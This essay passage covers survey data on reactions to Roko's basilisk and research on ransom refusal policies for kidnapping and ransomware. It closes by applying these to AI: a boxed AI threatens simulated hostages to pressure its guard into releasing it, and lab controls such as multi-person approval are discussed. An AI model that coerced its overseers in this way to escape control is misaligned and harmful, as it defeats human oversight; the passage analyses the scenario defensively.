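Roko's argument has been public since 2010, and a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers included a section about it. Of the 1,606 people who answered whether the idea had ever made them anxious, 142 said yes, 189 said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 said no.

Respondents chose to take part, so the true proportions could be higher or lower, even among LessWrong's readers. Someone who was badly frightened might have avoided the site or skipped the questions. The organizers found only eight people who declined to say whether they had heard of the idea but answered the next section, so skipping probably made little difference.

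Most of the anxiety was brief. When the organizers asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about the threat, 804 respondents reported some worry, far more than had admitted to anxiety in the earlier question. Of these, 711 had worried for an hour at most, and often for a few seconds. The other 93 had worried for a day or more, including four who had worried for years. Only 29 people said they were worried at the time of the survey, and another 60 said they worried about everything.

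Fear of the threat was more common among people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder, which suggests that it depended more on temperament than on how convincing the argument was. Only 75 people, about 5% of those who answered, thought Roko's argument was correct, and eight of them also said they didn't know what the argument was.

The threat works only if people give more money or do more work than they otherwise would have; frightening them isn't enough. In the survey, people who thought the argument was correct and people who had ever worried about it were each about twice as likely to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute.

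A simpler explanation for this than compliance is that people who take AI seriously enough to worry about Roko's threat are also likely to worry about AI in general, and to donate for that reason. The survey's author thought this was probably what had happened, but couldn't confirm it from the data. The amounts were also small. The people who thought the argument was correct had given a total of $6,601, about 5% of all the money donated, which is no more than their share of the respondents. The most common donation among people who had worried was $10. Roko's AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income, so anyone who believed in the punishment and gave only $10 was still risking it.

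A better test would compare what the same people gave before and after they first heard of the threat, but nobody seems to have done this. The forum commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* claimed that nobody had changed their investment in AI because of the threat, and explained that people are lazy and that human psychology can't process threats of this kind. The commenter offered no data, and the survey is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it.

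According to *Roko's basilisk*, a few frightened LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives, so that a future AI couldn't reconstruct them and torture the copies. They were neither complying with the threat nor refusing to. Their effort didn't help the AI, and it took time they could have spent on useful work.

Roko is the clearest case of someone who claimed to comply. When a commenter asked if he was really following his own scheme of buying lottery tickets and promising the winnings to the cause, he answered "sure". The scheme was about the cheapest way to comply. Roko left LessWrong after Yudkowsky deleted the post, and came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

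## Whether refusal policies hold when the victim cares about hostages

Kidnapping for ransom is the best-documented kind of threat that exploits concern for another person. The kidnapper threatens a daughter, a husband or a fellow citizen to get what he wants from someone else. Records of these cases give some idea of whether people can keep a refusal policy when the hostage would suffer for it, and whether keeping it discourages kidnappers.

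### What a family would pay

Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, treated the crime as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage.
2. If he does, he demands a ransom, D.
3. The family offers an amount, C, which can be anything from nothing to D.
4. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may lose his temper and kill the hostage. The probability of this is t × (1 − C/D), where t is a number between 0 and 1, so it is zero if the family offers everything and t if it offers nothing.
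5. If he keeps his temper, he chooses whether to release the hostage for C or kill the hostage anyway.
6. The police catch him with probability q. If he has released the hostage, the family then gets its money back.

A kidnapper who keeps his temper never kills in step 5, since killing the hostage would bring him no money and a harsher sentence. If he could never lose his temper, he would have to accept any offer, and a family that knew this would offer next to nothing. So his threat depends entirely on the chance that he will act against his own interests. Roko's AI has the same problem, since it gains nothing by punishing people once it exists.

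Suppose the family counts the hostage's death as a loss of W = $4 million, t is 0.25 and q is 0.2. The kidnapper does best to demand the most that the family would pay in full, which is

D = t/(1 + t) × W/(1 − q),

or $1 million. Paying costs the family $800,000 on average, because the police have a one in five chance of recovering the money. Offering nothing means a 25% chance that the hostage dies, which is an expected loss of $1 million, so the family pays. If he demanded $1.25 million, the family would do better to offer half of it and risk his temper.

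The ransom is proportional to W, so a family that cares twice as much pays twice as much. If capture is as bad for the kidnapper as losing $2 million, kidnapping is worthwhile for him only when W is above $2 million.

A family would usually be better off if it could bind itself in advance to pay nothing. Each kidnapping would then cost it $1 million on average instead of $800,000, but refusing is still the better policy unless more than 80% of the kidnappers would go ahead anyway. For other values of t this limit is 1/(1 + t), which is always above one half. When an AI threatened simulated people with a million units of harm, the limit was far lower, and refusing was the better policy for Priya only if no more than one known refuser in 20,000 would be threatened anyway.

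The difference comes from the size of the demand. The kidnapper raises his demand until paying is almost as bad as refusing, while the AI demanded only Priya's weekends, no matter how many hostages it had. A small demand backed by an enormous threat is therefore much harder to refuse than one that takes nearly everything the victim would give.

Selten's family can't bind itself, though, and most families never face a second kidnapping, so they have no reputation to protect. Better policing helps them, but it also raises the best ransom to demand. If q rises to 0.5, that ransom goes up to $1.6 million, because the family is more likely to get the money back. Even so, the kidnapper wouldn't attempt the kidnapping, because he would now expect to lose by it.

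*Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) lets the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage survives. Releasing the hostage is still the kidnapper's best choice if the police try harder to catch him after a killing. Release may not be his best choice if it makes him more likely to go to prison, perhaps because a freed hostage can describe him.

### Why governments break their pledges

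Governments have a better reason than families to refuse, because they expect more kidnappings. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself never to negotiate. In their model, which Sandler and Arce (2003) describe in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how often attempts to take hostages fail. Terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. The government doesn't know in advance whom they will capture, so it doesn't know how much it would lose by refusing.

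Suppose that giving in costs the government 50, including the harm from later kidnappings that this would encourage. Refusing costs it 20 if the hostage is an unknown traveler and 200 if the hostages are a class of schoolchildren. It will keep its pledge in the first case and regret it in the second. Terrorists can foresee this too. Let v be the share of captures in which the government gives in. If half of all attempts fail, a concession is worth 30 to the terrorists, and an attempt without one costs them 2, the average attempt is worth

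0.5v × 30 − (1 − 0.5v) × 2 = 16v − 2

to them. This is positive if v is above 1/8. A government that stood firm in five captures out of six would still be worth attacking, and terrorists can raise v by choosing hostages whom it would find hard to abandon.

Lapan and Sandler found that the pledge deters everyone only under demanding conditions. Terrorists must believe it, the government must know beforehand what it would lose by refusing, protection must be good enough to stop attempts from succeeding, and terrorists must have nothing to gain except concessions. A group that wants publicity or martyrdom may attack even if it is certain it will get no concessions. In a later chapter in *Terrorism*, Sandler and Arce (2007) counted at least five unstated assumptions behind such policies and concluded that they seldom hold.

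Governments with firm public refusal policies have given in. Sandler and Arce's examples include the Reagan administration, which traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974. Pressure from voters probably matters. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) cites a finding that democratic governments are more likely to pay ransoms before elections.

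Governments face more pressure to concede when other countries pay ransoms. In 2014 the Islamic State group released French and Spanish hostages, reportedly for ransom, and killed American and British ones. The following year President Obama kept the ban on US government concessions but said the government would not prosecute families for paying. This was humane, but it also gave kidnappers a reason to keep approaching American families.

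A government could make its pledge more credible by putting it in the constitution or arranging a heavy penalty for breaking it. It might also refuse demands to protect its reputation, if it cared enough about preventing future kidnappings. But a rule strict enough to stop a president from trading arms for three hostages would also stop him from making a trade to save a class of children, and many voters would not want that.

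### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

A refusal policy is worthwhile only if giving in would have encouraged more kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They used a statistical model of kidnapping frequency that allows the underlying rate to change abruptly at unknown dates. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

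Brandt and colleagues also found that terrorist casualties generally didn't reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the large share of religious fundamentalists among the terrorists. This fits Lapan and Sandler's warning about groups that gain something even when an operation fails.

The concessions may not have caused the extra kidnappings. A terrorist group that is growing stronger may take more hostages and win more concessions, even if neither affects the other. Countries that pay may also have more tourists or aid workers in dangerous places. Governments often pay in secret, so some apparent refusals may have been payments.

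Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, tried to deal with some of these problems. Their data covered 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries from 1978 to 2005. The authorities negotiated in about a third of these cases, and terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in about a sixth. To separate the effect of negotiating from fixed differences between countries and worldwide trends, Arin and colleagues looked at changes within each country and controlled for the year. They also used earlier negotiation rates to predict the current one, so that they wouldn't mistake an effect of a sudden wave of hostage-taking for its cause.

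The terror index is the logarithm of one plus the sum of incidents, deaths and hostages. At the average negotiation rate, a 1% increase in the rate raised this index by about 0.7%. The main estimate implies that switching from never negotiating to always negotiating would multiply the total inside the logarithm by about 2.7. This is a large effect, but the regression had only 240 observations, and growth in terrorists' strength over several years could still bias the estimate.

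Arin and colleagues also concluded that failed negotiations encourage terrorists even more than successful ones, because the corresponding figure for successful negotiations was only about 0.4%. But this comparison is misleading, because the percentages differ only because successful negotiations are rarer. The underlying coefficients are almost identical (0.98 for all negotiations and 1.04 for successful ones). Better evidence is that the success rate no longer mattered when they put both rates into one regression, which suggests that terrorists may respond to a government's willingness to talk, whether or not the talks succeed.

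They found no evidence that refusing to negotiate over hostages led terrorists to switch to bombings, or that one country's policy affected the number of attacks elsewhere. Monthly data for individual countries were less clear. Attacks rose after negotiations in Iraq and Lebanon but fell in Colombia.

Both studies support the claim that concessions encourage kidnapping, but refusing to make concessions doesn't stop it. Terrorists kidnapped 84 Americans between 2001 and 2016, more than any other nationality, although the United States officially made no concessions. The number might have been higher if the United States had paid ransoms. Some of the kidnappers wanted publicity, and kidnappers of Americans can also make their demands on another government.

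### Freezing a family's money

Italy took the decision away from families with a 1991 law that freezes all the assets of a kidnapping victim and the victim's family and makes it a crime to try to negotiate with the kidnappers, according to The Irish Times' *The ransom option*. The law resembles the bet that Schelling's house buyer made to stop himself from paying too much, except that the family doesn't choose the arrangement and can't pay someone to cancel it.

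The official figures that the newspaper cites make the law look more effective than it was. Kidnappers took 631 people in Italy from 1969 to 1991, or about 27 a year, and 38 in the years after the law, or about six a year. But kidnapping had peaked in the late 1970s and was already falling before the law. Politicians were also pressing the police to end the kidnappings, and drug trafficking offered criminal groups another way to make money. The figures may also have missed some cases, because families who wanted to pay had a new reason not to tell the police.

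The law didn't always stop payments. In 1997 kidnappers seized Giuseppe Soffiantini, a textile manufacturer, and demanded 10 billion lire, then about £3.4 million. They held him for 237 days and cut off part of each ear. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reports that the kidnappers received 5 billion lire despite the freeze. The Irish Times says the law can feel like a second imprisonment to a victim's family.

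It also isn't clear that hostages are safer when their families can't pay. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in the encyclopedia article *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnappings less frequent but may affect how long they last and how many hostages die. Italian kidnappings were significantly shorter under policies designed to stop families from paying, which is fairly encouraging. A kidnapper has less reason to wait if he doesn't expect to be paid.

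*Evidence of Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) examines Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and finds that hostage deaths became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing the hostage. This finding concerns prison sentences and isn't direct evidence about the asset freeze, but any policy that makes a hostage less valuable alive could carry a similar risk.

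### Ransomware and bans on paying

Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Cartwright and colleagues apply both kidnapping models to these attacks. The victim pays if she values her files more than the ransom, and because she may never face another attack, her threat not to pay isn't credible. The criminal does best if victims expect him to destroy the files of people who refuse and reliably return those of people who pay, and some gangs provide customer service.

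Attacks are also very cheap. Suppose a successful attack brings in $1,000 and a failed attempt costs the criminal ten cents. In the second model, defenses deter him only if they stop more than 99.99% of his attempts. Keeping good backups is easier and makes paying a ransom pointless, but criminals may still attack people who have backups because they can't tell in advance who will pay.

Every payment therefore harms other potential victims. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* studies this in a game where several firms decide over many periods whether to pay, and each payment makes further attacks on all of them more likely. Suppose a firm can pay $40,000 to recover files worth $100,000, but paying leads to attacks that cost others $80,000. Paying saves the firm $60,000 but causes a net loss of $20,000 once the harm to others is counted. A manager would refuse only if she gave strangers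 a weight above 0.75. At Priya's weight of 0.2, she would count the harm to others as $16,000, less than the firm's $60,000 gain, and pay.

A ban with a large enough fine could change her decision. North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying ransoms in 2021, and Florida introduced a similar ban in 2022. In 2024 a gang attacked Florida's health department anyway and published stolen records after its deadline passed. The attack shows that criminals will sometimes test or ignore such a ban, though one case can't show whether the ban reduced the total number of attacks.

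In January 2025 the British government proposed banning ransom payments by all public bodies, including hospitals, schools and local councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Government departments already had a rule against paying. Other organizations would have to tell the government before they paid, so that officials could advise them and check whether the payment would break sanctions. In July 2025 the government reported that nearly three quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban, and said it would go ahead. The ban required legislation, but the cyber security bill the government introduced that November did not include it.

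A ban on ransom payments is hardest to keep when lives depend on the locked files. In 2024 a ransomware attack on a company that analyzed blood tests for London hospitals delayed thousands of appointments and procedures. One hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. A hospital manager who expected more deaths might pay illegally, or ministers might let her pay. Criminals who expected this would have a reason to target hospitals, just as the terrorists in Lapan and Sandler's model would look for valuable hostages.

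There are few reliable figures on how many ransomware victims pay. Cartwright and colleagues report estimates from 2% to 40% for CryptoLocker, an early and very profitable ransomware program. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers, says the share of its clients who paid fell from about 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Its clients aren't typical of all victims, and it has a commercial interest in the subject, but such a large fall is probably real. The fall shows that organizations can learn to refuse, perhaps mainly because they have better backups. But when an attack costs almost nothing, criminals can profit even if only one victim in a hundred pays.

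### From kidnappers to a future AI

Dave, who guards an AI in a sealed computer, is like a government that has promised never to pay ransom. If the AI threatens simulated people, the policy he adopted calmly may now look monstrous to him. Governments with experienced advisers have broken such promises to free a few hostages. Dave would be alone, and the AI could threaten millions, so privately resolving to refuse is unlikely to be enough if he believes the hostages are real.

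Italy's law suggests that a better arrangement would make Dave unable to give in. His laboratory could require several people to approve any connection to the outside world, and keep them from reading the AI's messages. This should work better than freezing a family's money, because the laboratory controls the AI's connections, while a family can often borrow from friends. It could still fail if Dave told his colleagues about the hostages, since they might feel the same pity.

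Stopping Priya from working on weekends is much harder. Her laboratory could lock its doors on Saturdays, but she could still think about her research at home, and the lock would also prevent useful work unrelated to the threat. Outside enforcement works best when the threatener demands one specific act that other people can see and block.

A government that refuses kidnappers' demands may also protect later travelers, because kidnappers learn from the results of earlier demands. Priya doesn't have this reason to refuse, because Roko's AI arrives only once. The estimates of how concessions affect later kidnappings are therefore very weak evidence about whether refusing would deter the AI.

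Families and police can also estimate how likely a kidnapper is to kill from what he and others like him have done. The kidnapper, in turn, can read about refusals in the newspaper and look for easier targets. For an AI that nobody has built, t in Selten's model is a guess. The AI can read about refusals only once it exists, and by then it no longer needs Priya's help.

Giving in to a kidnapper is tempting partly because the hostage is a particular person. The same effect made people generous to Rokia, the girl in the charity experiment, and it must be far stronger for a parent who hears their child on the telephone. Developers should find it easier to refuse threats against simulated people who don't exist yet, because those people have no names or voices. An AI that already existed could remove this advantage by letting its hostages talk to the developers.

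Kidnapping cases also can't show how people respond to threats when they like what the threatener wants. Soffiantini's family didn't want his kidnappers to be richer, whereas Priya would be pleased if the AI arrived sooner. Her refusal would probably be less stubborn than theirs, because she wouldn't have their anger to sustain it.

The comparison with ransomware is closest for AIs that are already running and could threaten many people with little effort. Such an AI could see who gave in, adjust its demands and try again, as ransomware gangs do. Individual refusals would do little to discourage it if one person in a hundred still complied, so laboratories and governments would have more reason to forbid compliance and make it difficult.
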